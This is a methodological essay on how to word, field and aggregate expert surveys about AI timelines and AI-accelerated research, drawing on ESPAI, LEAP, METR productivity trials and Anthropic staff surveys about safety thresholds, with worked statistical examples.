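Based on their question testing, Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have taken FAOL to require employers to adopt the machines, although the wording said the opposite. Careful readers can make this mistake too, as Sarma and colleagues did when they described FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.

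### A test to separate the causes

A survey could measure most of these effects at once by varying the features independently. Everyone would answer in the fixed-years format, for 10, 20 and 40 years, and the survey would make four random choices for each person:

1. The question is about tasks or about occupations.
2. The instruction to assume no major disruption is present or absent.
3. The questions about single occupations come before the forecast or after it.
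4. The definition ends with the sentence "Machines that could do the work count even if every employer still hires people", or it doesn't.

This produces 16 versions, but everyone contributes to all four comparisons, so the sample doesn't need to be 16 times as large. For example, half of the sample sees the disruption instruction and half doesn't, whatever else is on their forms. With a standard deviation of 34 points, detecting a 10-point effect of any one feature takes about 360 people in total. Testing whether two features interact requires more. For example, the occupation questions might lower forecasts about occupations but not forecasts about tasks. Detecting a 10-point difference between those two effects takes four times as many people, or about 1,450. In the 2023 survey, 2,488 people gave a usable answer about either HLMI or FAOL.

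Researchers can't randomly assign what respondents have in mind, but they can ask at the end of the survey whether respondents counted physical work such as plumbing. If a much larger share say yes after the question about occupations than after the one about tasks, the two words bring different kinds of work to mind.

The gap to explain is the 22-point difference between the mean probabilities of HLMI and FAOL within 20 years. If it disappears when the questions' other features are equal, respondents regard HLMI and FAOL as much the same event, and the surrounding text produced the difference. If most of it remains, researchers do think automating all occupations is harder, and the two forecasts are about different events.

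### Average, separate or unstable?

A designer who finds a framing effect can average the versions, report them separately or conclude that respondents have no stable forecast. ESPAI averages the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats with equal weight because Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. This is reasonable when both formats ask about the same event. Averaging partly cancels the errors if one format produces forecasts that are too early and the other too late, as the explanation about starting points implies, but it doesn't help if both err in the same direction. The separate results belong next to the combined date of 2047, because a reader who sees only that date can't tell that the format alone can double the forecast time to HLMI.

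ESPAI reports HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski objects that readers will remember only one number and pick the one they prefer. Of seven papers that cited either 2023 date, he found that six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He also finds it inconsistent to separate these questions while merging the two formats, and prefers to pool everything. The citation count is a good reason to put both dates in the same sentence of a summary. The charge of inconsistency is weaker, because the two formats are designed to cover the same event, while nobody has shown that respondents see HLMI and FAOL as the same event. If they don't, a pooled date isn't a forecast of either.

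The most sceptical response to framing effects is that experts have no forecast to report. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable, and Grace and colleagues treat the effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the aggregate answers. Perhaps most respondents have never settled on a date for HLMI and make one up when asked, so the form of the question strongly influences their answer.

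But the answers aren't arbitrary. Within the fixed-probabilities format, the typical 50% date for HLMI came about 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 8 to 17), after Grace and colleagues excluded the most extreme answers. Even the 2023 format that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022. Forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Something other than wording must have changed, most likely opinion. The changes between 2016 and 2022 are less reassuring, because the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later.

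A third type of question gives some support to the HLMI dates. ESPAI asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median time to reach human level would be 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, each answer covers only one area, and the slowest area would determine when machines can do everything.

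A survey could also test whether respondents have a stable view by showing them the conflict. Someone who has given 5, 20 and 50 years could see that her answers imply roughly a 23% chance within 10 years and a 77% chance within 40, and decide whether to change the dates or accept the probabilities. If people who start from different question formats then reach similar forecasts, their disagreement came from the format. If they remain far apart, or simply accept whatever the survey shows them, the sceptics' case is stronger.

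A framing effect matters to a planner when the question formats produce estimates on different sides of the probability that would change a decision. A precaution worth taking at a 5% chance of HLMI within 10 years is justified under either format, since the medians are 10% and about 23%. But if a programme makes sense only at a 40% chance within 20 years, the survey can't settle the decision, however many researchers take part, because the median is 30% with fixed years and 50% with fixed probabilities.

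## Asking AI developers about acceleration

However well a question is worded, respondents can only report beliefs based on the information they have. Much of the evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development is held by frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models. Their developers see unreleased models and unpublished experiments, but they also have a commercial interest in the answer and must keep much of what they know confidential. Surveys that recruit through published papers also miss many of these developers.

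### Who ends up in the sample

Portfolio reports that for the 2024 ESPAI, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%, compared with 15% the year before. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The survey team thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

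Low response rates skew the sample too. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that contacted 2,652 authors, in which respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia. According to a reader's comment on AI Impacts' forum post about the 2023 ESPAI results, academics were about 1.5 times as likely as people in industry to take part. An analyst can correct for this by giving each answer from industry more weight, but that doesn't add the views of people who were never invited because their employer had stopped publishing.

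A large sample doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that 79 of the 1,580 respondents, or 5%, worked at frontier companies (an invented figure). If they gave a fast-progress scenario a 40% chance on average and everyone else gave it 20%, the survey's average would be 21%, and readers couldn't tell from it that the best-informed group disagreed with the rest.

Murphy and colleagues recruited technical staff at frontier companies to LEAP, alongside highly cited scientists, economists and policy experts. Portfolio notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. The leaders may know more, or they may have more reason to sound optimistic. A designer can't tell which from the answers alone. But the designer can ask respondents where they work, whether they own shares in an AI company and whether they have used unreleased models, and publish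 the results separately for each group.

Commercial interests can push developers' answers in either direction. A developer with shares in her employer gains if investors believe that AI is about to transform research. But if the company has promised stricter safeguards once AI speeds up research dramatically, its staff also have a reason to answer that the current model has not yet done so.

Confidentiality is easier to handle, because a developer can give a probability without describing the experiment behind it. In a small group, however, the probability itself can reveal confidential information. If the only five respondents from one company all move from 20% to 60% in a month, competitors will guess that the company has trained something new. The published tables should therefore combine companies and leave out very small groups.

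### What "twice as fast" can mean

A developer who says AI makes her twice as fast may mean that a typical task takes half the time, that she produces twice as much in a week, or that her company's models are improving at twice the old pace.

Suppose she works 40 hours a week and spends 40% of them, or 16 hours, writing code. AI doubles her coding speed and does nothing for the rest of her work. The coding now takes 8 hours, and the same week's work takes 32 hours instead of 40. Doubling her coding speed has shortened the whole by only 20%, which makes her 1.25 times as fast. With c for the share of time spent coding and s for the speed-up in coding:

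overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − c + c/s)

Even if coding took no time at all, the other 24 hours would remain and the overall speed-up would be 1.67.

This formula assumes that she does the same tasks as before. In practice, people do more of a task when it takes less time. In a standard economic model (the Cobb-Douglas production function), she still codes for 16 hours a week but writes twice as much code, and her total output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32.

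METR researcher Kwa (2026) applies the same model to Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of their work and AI helped with nothing else, their output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code lowers this to 2.3–2.7. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the range falls to 1.8–2.1. Kwa estimates a factor of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

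Producing more work with AI doesn't necessarily produce more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April and asked how AI had changed both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent thought that the previous month's tasks would have taken three times as long without AI, but that AI had increased the value of the work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured in time, the week's speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, but the academic would never have built the website without AI.

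Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) offers a rough conversion, for a company whose computing power stays the same:

pace of AI research = (speed-up of staff)^0.55

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × (pace of AI research) + 1/3

The last third is progress from using more computing power to train models, which faster staff don't affect. For the developer who codes twice as fast, the staff speed-up of 1.25 becomes 1.13 for research and 1.09 for AI progress. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also considers somewhat plausible, would give final figures of 1.05 and 1.11. Doubling coding speed would therefore make AI progress about 5–11% faster than without AI tools.

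Even that overstates what a forecaster should add to the current trend, because the trend already includes the help that developers get from AI now. In METR's survey, the same respondents estimated the gain in the value of their work for three dates:

| | March 2025 | March 2026 | March 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gain in the value of work | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| Pace of AI progress compared with no AI tools, on Redwood Research's conversion | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.44 |

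Going from 1.31 to 1.44 is a rise of only 10%, much less than a gain of 2.5 times might suggest. Applied to Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, it would mean 15.4 points a year. The calculation is crude, since few of these respondents work at frontier companies and the conversion is a guess. Still, a developer can honestly report that AI has doubled her output and also expect next year's progress to be about as fast as this year's. Researchers who want a forecast of progress therefore have to ask for it directly.

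### Developers' estimates and the clock

All of these figures depend on developers knowing how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that tested whether they do. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

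Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer on average with AI, so the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect even after doing the work themselves.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results:

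| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One explained that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the table shows. Some developers also worked on something else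 while AI agents were running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

The 2025 trial is a good reason not to treat a developer's self-estimate as a measurement. Still, it would be a mistake to correct today's self-estimates by subtracting the 39 percentage points by which the trial's developers were wrong, because the tools have changed and so have the tasks people choose to do with them. In METR's survey of technical workers, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the trial and have adjusted their answers. A designer could test this by describing the trial to a random half of the respondents before asking them about their own speed-up, though the test would not show which half was closer to the truth.

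Analysing records of actual work avoids relying on memory but has a similar problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of METR's technical staff would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without an AI coding agent on the tasks they used it for. The paper suggests that their true productivity gain was substantially lower, since people give AI the tasks it is good at.

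### Staff surveys in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing how they tested it. Some of Anthropic's cards include surveys of its staff, and the company uses the results to help decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Their estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, according to the model's card as quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's essay. If only one person answered 700%, removing that answer would lower the mean to 115%.

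A more important question in the same survey was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises how Anthropic asked it. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a thousand. The form's title named the safety level at stake, and a heading described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see" within three months.

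Five of the 16 chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never given a direct answer. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Following up on only one kind of answer biases the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose two of the five high answers and two of the eleven low ones were mistakes. The correct number of high answers would still be five. If the company contacts only the people who gave high answers, it corrects only the two mistakes among them and reports three high answers.

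METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option below 1% or a box where respondents can enter any percentage. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of METR's review. Anthropic didn't veto it or remove anything, but outside reviewers of staff surveys still depend on the company's permission.

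Anthropic's system card for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes a survey of 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. This time Anthropic didn't follow up with them, although it suspected that a conversation would have brought the numbers down. Even if the 18 were a random sample, four out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 9% to 45% of comparable staff.

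The same card also put the productivity gain at about four times. METR mentions an internal Slack poll of 130 people, which is a much better sample size. Redwood Research objects that Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people spent answering it, so outsiders can't tell what "productivity" meant.

The meaning of a reported productivity gain greatly affects how close Anthropic appears to be to its safety threshold, which is AI roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimates that this would take a productivity gain of around 40 times, about ten times the gain it observed. On Redwood Research's conversion, a gain of 5.3 times would be enough. If that conversion is right and the staff really are working four times as fast, AI progress is already about 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI. Redwood Research doubts that they are, and its own low-confidence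 guess at the speed-up is 1.55.

Its essay also proposes a precise definition. Imagine that the company could give up AI and instead have every employee do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. The speed-up from AI is the factor at which the company would be indifferent between the two. Combining this with METR's idea of asking about value gives a short set of questions for developers:

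> 1. Without AI tools, how many months would you have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's?
>
> 2. Suppose your company had to choose between keeping its AI tools and having everyone work X times as fast at everything without them. At what value of X would the two be equally good for its research?
>
> 3. By how many points will the highest ECI score rise between 1 November 2026 and 1 November 2027? (Low, middle and high numbers.)

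Few employees can see the whole company, so the second question may suit managers better. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, while Redwood Research prefers employees who understand the different definitions and are interested in forecasting AI. Those employees may also be the most convinced that AI is accelerating, so a designer who follows Redwood's advice should also survey a random sample of staff and report the two groups separately.

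An outside organisation should run the survey if the company allows it, because employees may hesitate to tell their employer that its flagship product saves them no time. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, for example, starts by asking employees for their names.

### The probability of a gain if a condition holds

Developers who disagree about next year's progress may disagree about what AI will soon be able to do, or about how much difference it will make. A conditional forecast separates these. It asks for the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds, together with the probability of the condition:

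> 1. What is the probability that, by 1 May 2027, METR will have reported that an AI system does better than human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a person a month?
>
> 2. If METR reports this by then, what is the probability that the highest ECI score will rise by at least 20 points between 1 November 2026 and 1 November 2027?
>
> 3. If METR does not report this by then, what is the probability of that rise?

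Suppose one developer thinks the condition has an 80% chance of being met, and that a large gain has a 25% chance if it is. Another puts these chances at 25% and 80%. If both rule out a large gain without the condition, each forecasts a 20% chance of one overall. But news that such a system exists should raise the first developer's forecast to 25% and the second's to 80%. A planner can use these two conditional answers as soon as the news arrives, without running another survey.

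The answers don't measure how much the condition would speed up progress. An AI system that good at research would probably have a very high ECI score, so if it arrived by May, much of the year's gain would already have happened. A respondent who gives 60% if the condition holds and 10% if it doesn't may still think that AI will contribute little to research before November.

A question about acceleration has to specify whether progress counts regardless of its cause. This distinction has already mattered at Anthropic, which tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, using mostly internal tests. With Mythos Preview, the trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic split the data, but the company concluded that the gains came from something other than AI's help with research.

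### Six years of progress in two

Questions about acceleration need detailed definitions, as a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute shows. Its central question was whether there would be a two-year period before 2029 with as much AI progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The pilot measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms. Growth in effective compute is the factor by which a developer would have needed to increase computing power to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

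Compressing six years of progress into two takes more than tripling the annual growth factor, because growth compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in total. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year rather than thirtyfold.

METR's report on the pilot (2025) gives results for ten superforecasters and eight people it calls experts, who have experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The median expert gave the compression a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Participants then estimated the same probability assuming that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median rose only to 20.5%.

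Scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference to participants' forecasts, since many already expected such scores by 2027. Survey designers can expect forecasts to change little when respondents already consider a condition almost certain.

The pilot also asked about extreme consequences, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had accelerated tenfold. Their disagreement was mostly about what very fast AI progress would do to the world, which a single question about catastrophe would not have revealed.

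The survey included only eight experts, and METR acknowledges that they don't represent AI experts in general and that some of the medians are fragile. Participants also don't all seem to have had the same event in mind. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. The definition relied on a hypothetical panel to judge when two models were equally capable, so respondents had little to check their interpretation against.

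The baseline causes trouble too. The formal question used the pace of 2018–2024, but METR's introduction describes the same acceleration as three years of recent progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. If progress sped up in 2024, the second description sets a higher bar. On the ECI, three times the pace before April 2024 would be about 24 points a year, and three times the recent pace would be 42. The invented respondent A gives a 10% chance to a gain of more than 24 points and practically none to a gain of 42. (Effective compute may not have sped up as the ECI did.)

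### A tenfold claim in ESPAI

ESPAI's question about an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI sets off ever faster progress, also specifies a tenfold acceleration within five years, so respondents can't count a modest speed-up as an explosion. But they judge whether the argument for this acceleration is right, not how likely the acceleration is. The argument is only that the acceleration *could* happen, so someone who gives the acceleration a 10% chance can still think the argument is right. The median answer of 41–60% is therefore not a conditional probability of explosive progress.

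The same tenfold increase in pace can also produce very different amounts of technological progress over five years. If the pace stayed normal for 59 months and then became ten times faster for one, the five years would contain 5.75 years of progress at the old rate. They would contain about 19.5 years if the pace rose to that level by the same percentage each month, and 50 if it jumped at the start. METR's pilot avoided this problem by asking how much progress a whole two-year period would contain. ESPAI could do the same by asking for the probability that, if AI systems did nearly all research, the next five years would bring at least as much progress as 20 years at today's pace. The question would still need a measure of technological progress, which is far harder to define than progress on AI benchmarks.

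### Checking conditional answers

A respondent who has given conditional forecasts has also, without noticing, given an overall one. With C for the condition and P for probability, the law of total probability is:

P(gain) = P(C) × P(gain if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(gain if not C)

A has already given a gain of at least 20 points a 26% chance. Suppose that A now gives the condition about month-long research projects a 50% chance, and a gain of at least 20 points a 60% chance if it holds. These two answers alone contribute 30%, more than A's overall figure, and the form can work out what A would have to believe about the other case:

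P(gain if not C) = (26% − 50% × 60%) / 50% = −8%

Since no probability can be negative, at least one of the three answers has to change. If A lowers the probability of the condition to 30%, the implied probability of a large gain without such a system is 11%, and the form can ask whether A agrees with that figure. If a respondent answers all three conditional questions, the form can show the implied overall probability next to the original answer. Small differences may come from rounding and don't need a warning.

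The same check gives a rough reading of the pilot's medians. If the superforecasters' 8% and 18% came from one person, that person could give the condition at most a 44% chance, because 8 is 44% of 18. Suppose that both groups gave it 30%. If the condition then failed, the superforecasters' forecast would fall to about 4% and the experts' would stay near 20%. METR concludes that observing AI's performance on month-long projects would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration. On these figures, it would do so only if the AI systems succeeded. (Individual answers would have to confirm this.)

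The check also tests whether a confident respondent has given extreme outcomes enough probability. B gives only a 0.5% chance to a gain of at least 20 points. If B also thinks such a gain would have a 30% chance once AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, then to be consistent, B can give AI at most a 1.7% chance of reaching that ability. If B thinks AI has a 10% chance of reaching it, the overall probability of the gain must be at least 3%, six times B's original answer.

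## Combining the answers and reporting them

A survey collects only a few numbers from each respondent. To turn them into a published forecast, the survey team fits a curve to each person's numbers, combines the curves and chooses which figures to print. Adamczewski reworked all of these steps for the 2023 ESPAI. Fitting different curves hardly changed the overall forecast, but combining them differently changed it a lot.

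### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

If everyone answered the same question in the same format, a report can present the raw answers without fitting curves, which would add assumptions. ESPAI needs fitted curves because half of its respondents give probabilities and the other half give dates. Comparing surveys from different years also requires curves, since "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each survey.

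Earlier ESPAI analyses used the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long right tail. It has two parameters, shape and scale. Two points from a respondent determine both parameters, so the curve generally can't also pass through a third.

Suppose respondent E gives a low number of 8 ECI points, a middle number of 16 and a high number of 40. The gamma distribution that matches the first two numbers has its 90% quantile at 28, not 40. Under that distribution, a gain of more than 40 points has a 1.3% chance, compared with the 10% that E gave it.

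A more flexible curve can match all three answers. For instance, an analyst can join two halves of bell curves at E's median, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points below it and 18.7 points above it. This curve gives a 23% chance of a gain of at least 30 points, compared with 7.5% for the gamma. E's answers are the same in both cases, so the analyst's choice of curve triples the probability.

An analyst who keeps the gamma has to decide which errors matter most. The earlier analyses minimised squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities at each point. Adamczewski found that when the gamma couldn't match all three points, this method tended to fit two of them well and the third badly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance that a milestone would arrive within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

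In terms of squared error, that is about as bad as turning 50% into 60%, because both gaps are about 10 percentage points. But the fitted curve has cut the chance that the milestone takes longer than 150 years from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski recommends minimising log loss instead. With p for the stated probability and q for the fitted one:

log loss = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

For a fixed p, the loss is smallest when q equals p and grows without limit as q approaches 0% or 100%. Measured from that minimum, the loss from turning 90% into 99.98% is about 26 times the loss from turning 50% into 60%. The gamma still has only two parameters, so it can't match all three of E's answers exactly. The best gamma for E under log loss assigns about 14%, 43% and 92% to the three gains, where E gave 10%, 50% and 90%.

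Adamczewski prefers interpolation, which draws a smooth curve through all of a respondent's points. His interpolation method is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves so others can check the results.

None of this changed the overall forecast much. Fitting with squared error gave very poor fits for more than 15% of the responses, yet the combined curve looked almost the same with log loss or interpolation. Adamczewski thinks this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he says he doesn't fully understand it. In a small survey, one badly fitted curve out of 18 could noticeably change the average. Anyone who quotes an individual's probability for an extreme outcome should use the answer the person gave, not the fitted curve.

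### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Two more invented respondents, J and K, are each as confident as B, but their 80% ranges don't overlap. J's is 8 to 12 points and K's is 28 to 32.

One way to combine J's and K's answers is to average probabilities. For each possible gain, the analyst averages the probabilities that J and K give to a gain of that size or less. ESPAI and LEAP both build their combined curves this way, and statisticians call the result a linear pool. The other way is to average quantiles, which means averaging the two low numbers, then the two middle numbers, and so on.

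| | J | K | Average of probabilities | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 8 | 28 | 8.7 | 18 |
| Median | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% quantile | 12 | 32 | 31.3 | 22 |
| Chance of a gain between 15 and 25 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 99.9% |

Averaging probabilities keeps both peaks, one near 10 points and one near 30. Averaging quantiles produces a single narrow peak at 20, a gain that both respondents consider almost impossible. Both methods give a median of 20, so reporting only the median would be misleading with either one.

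Averaging quantiles makes sense if J and K are estimating the same thing with some error. If two people misread the same trend in opposite directions, both are probably wrong and the truth probably lies between their estimates. But if J expects a shortage of computing power and K expects AI to take over AI research, one of them may well be right, and a gain of 20 points may be the least likely result. AI forecasts often differ because of this second kind of disagreement, so averaging probabilities is the safer default. Respondents' written reasons can show which kind of disagreement they have.

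Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled curves aren't necessarily the most accurate forecast, because averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. For example, suppose two respondents start from 50% and each finds independent evidence that justifies 90%. Together, their evidence justifies about 99%, but the average is still 90%. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so their evidence overlaps and the right correction is smaller, but nobody knows how much smaller.

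### Taking the median

A third option is to take the median of the respondents' probabilities for each gain, or the median of their gains for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that these always give the same curve but had no proof. For an odd number of respondents, the proof is short. The middle probability of a gain of 20 points or less is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents have a 50% quantile of 20 or less. That is also exactly when the middle of their 50% quantiles is 20 or less, and the same holds for every other gain and probability. With an even number, the usual rule of averaging the two middle values breaks the match, although the difference is tiny in a large survey. (For J and K alone, the two versions are the two averages in the table.)

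The median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it can also hide the views of a large minority. For forecasters A, J and K, the probabilities of a gain of at least 25 points are 7.5%, practically zero and 99.9%, so the median is 7.5% and the mean is 36%. A planner worried about large gains would want to know that one of the three forecasters is almost certain of one.

Opinions about FAOL are similarly divided. In Adamczewski's analysis, the probabilities that FAOL arrives by 2080 or by 2100 form big clusters near 0% and near 100%. Taking the median gives lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for late dates than averaging does, so the combined forecast looks more certain. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because both versions of it give the same curve, but he has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

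The choice between mean and median can also determine whether opinion seems to have changed. When ESPAI asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, as Portfolio reports. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Both changes are real, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of answers changes. The shift looks dramatic in a report that gives only the median and minor in one that gives only the mean.

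Medians don't work for questions that ask respondents to divide 100% among several outcomes. If three respondents each put 100% on a different scenario, the median for every scenario is zero. LEAP reports averages for its scenario questions because the averages always add up to 100%.

### The geometric mean of odds

When probabilities are averaged, the difference between a small probability and a much smaller one also has little effect on the result. A puts the chance of a gain of at least 20 points at 26% and B puts it at 0.5%, so the average is about 13%. If B's answer were one in a million, the average would still be 13%.

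The geometric mean of odds takes such differences seriously. The analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n respondents together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For A and B:

√(0.351 × 0.00503) = 0.042, which is a probability of about 4%

On this figure, a safeguard against such a gain is worth its cost only if it prevents a loss about 25 times that cost. With the ordinary average, a loss seven or eight times the cost is enough.

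The method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and any product that includes zero is zero. If B rounds 0.5% down to 0%, the combined probability is 0%, even if a thousand other respondents agree with A. An answer of 100% means infinite odds and makes the combined probability 100%. If one respondent answers 0% and another answers 100%, the result is undefined.

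Many ESPAI respondents gave one of these answers, and many of the fitted curves come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. Computers also store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one, so they can store a probability of one in a billion billion but round its complement to exactly 100%. This biases the result toward very high probabilities.

One remedy is to replace every answer below some minimum with that minimum, and to limit high answers in the same way. The choice of minimum then largely determines the result:

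| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds for A's 26% and a rounded answer of 0% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

Adamczewski tried several limits on the ESPAI data and found that the ordinary average was roughly equivalent to a geometric mean that replaces answers below 10% with 10% and answers above 90% with 90%. He considers these limits extreme, since the survey asked half of the respondents about exactly those two probabilities. But many zeros in a survey are probably rounded, so a method that treats them as exact has a worse problem.

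More elaborate methods can do better when outcomes are available to test them. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) found in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* that most of the methods they tested beat both the simple average and the median. Some such methods give more weight to people with a good record, which an ESPAI respondent forecasting HLMI doesn't have. The organizers of a survey without such records can reasonably publish the average of probabilities as the main forecast, put the median next to it and release the anonymous answers so that others can try their own methods.

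### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives the rule for separating individual uncertainty from disagreement when the analyst has averaged probabilities:

variance of the combined forecast = average variance of the individual forecasts + average squared distance of the individual means from the combined mean

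The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The first term measures individual uncertainty and the second measures disagreement.

| Invented pair | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement | Total variance | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20.7 | 0 | 20.7 | 0% |
| J and K | 2.4 | 100 | 102.4 | 98% |

Murphy and colleagues used this rule to calculate the nearly even split between uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP's forecasts. The split varied by question. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variation in forecasts of the share of new drug sales in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered with AI, and 47% in forecasts of the share of ride-hailing trips in 2030 that will be in driverless cars.

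A report should give the sizes of individual uncertainty and disagreement as well as their shares of the total variance, because a component's share can fall while its size grows. In forecasts of the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 but only 53% for 2030. However, experts were less confident about the later date, and the combined standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. Splitting the variance and taking square roots shows that individual uncertainty rose from about 4.6 points to 16, and disagreement from about 3.4 to 15.

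The split also depends on whether people state their uncertainty correctly. The hit rate in Soll and Klayman's study of separate bounds implies that ranges should be 1.6 times as wide. If that held for all of LEAP's experts, the variance from individual uncertainty would be about 2.6 times as large, and its share would rise from 49% to about 71%. So the experts' real uncertainty may well be larger than their disagreement, although their stated ranges make the two about equal.

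Conditional questions can show more precisely why experts disagree. Karger and colleagues asked for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. They found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different economic effects, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A government trying to resolve the disagreement therefore has reason to study how companies use AI as well as how models score on benchmarks.

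### The confidence interval and the spread of opinion

The narrow band around the average curve in ESPAI's charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average. Researchers calculate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the original respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average each time.

The spread of opinion is far wider than the confidence interval for the mean. For the roughly 850 answers about the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 37%, but the middle 70% of answers run from 4% to 75%. A reader who mistook the first range for the second would conclude that AI researchers nearly agree.

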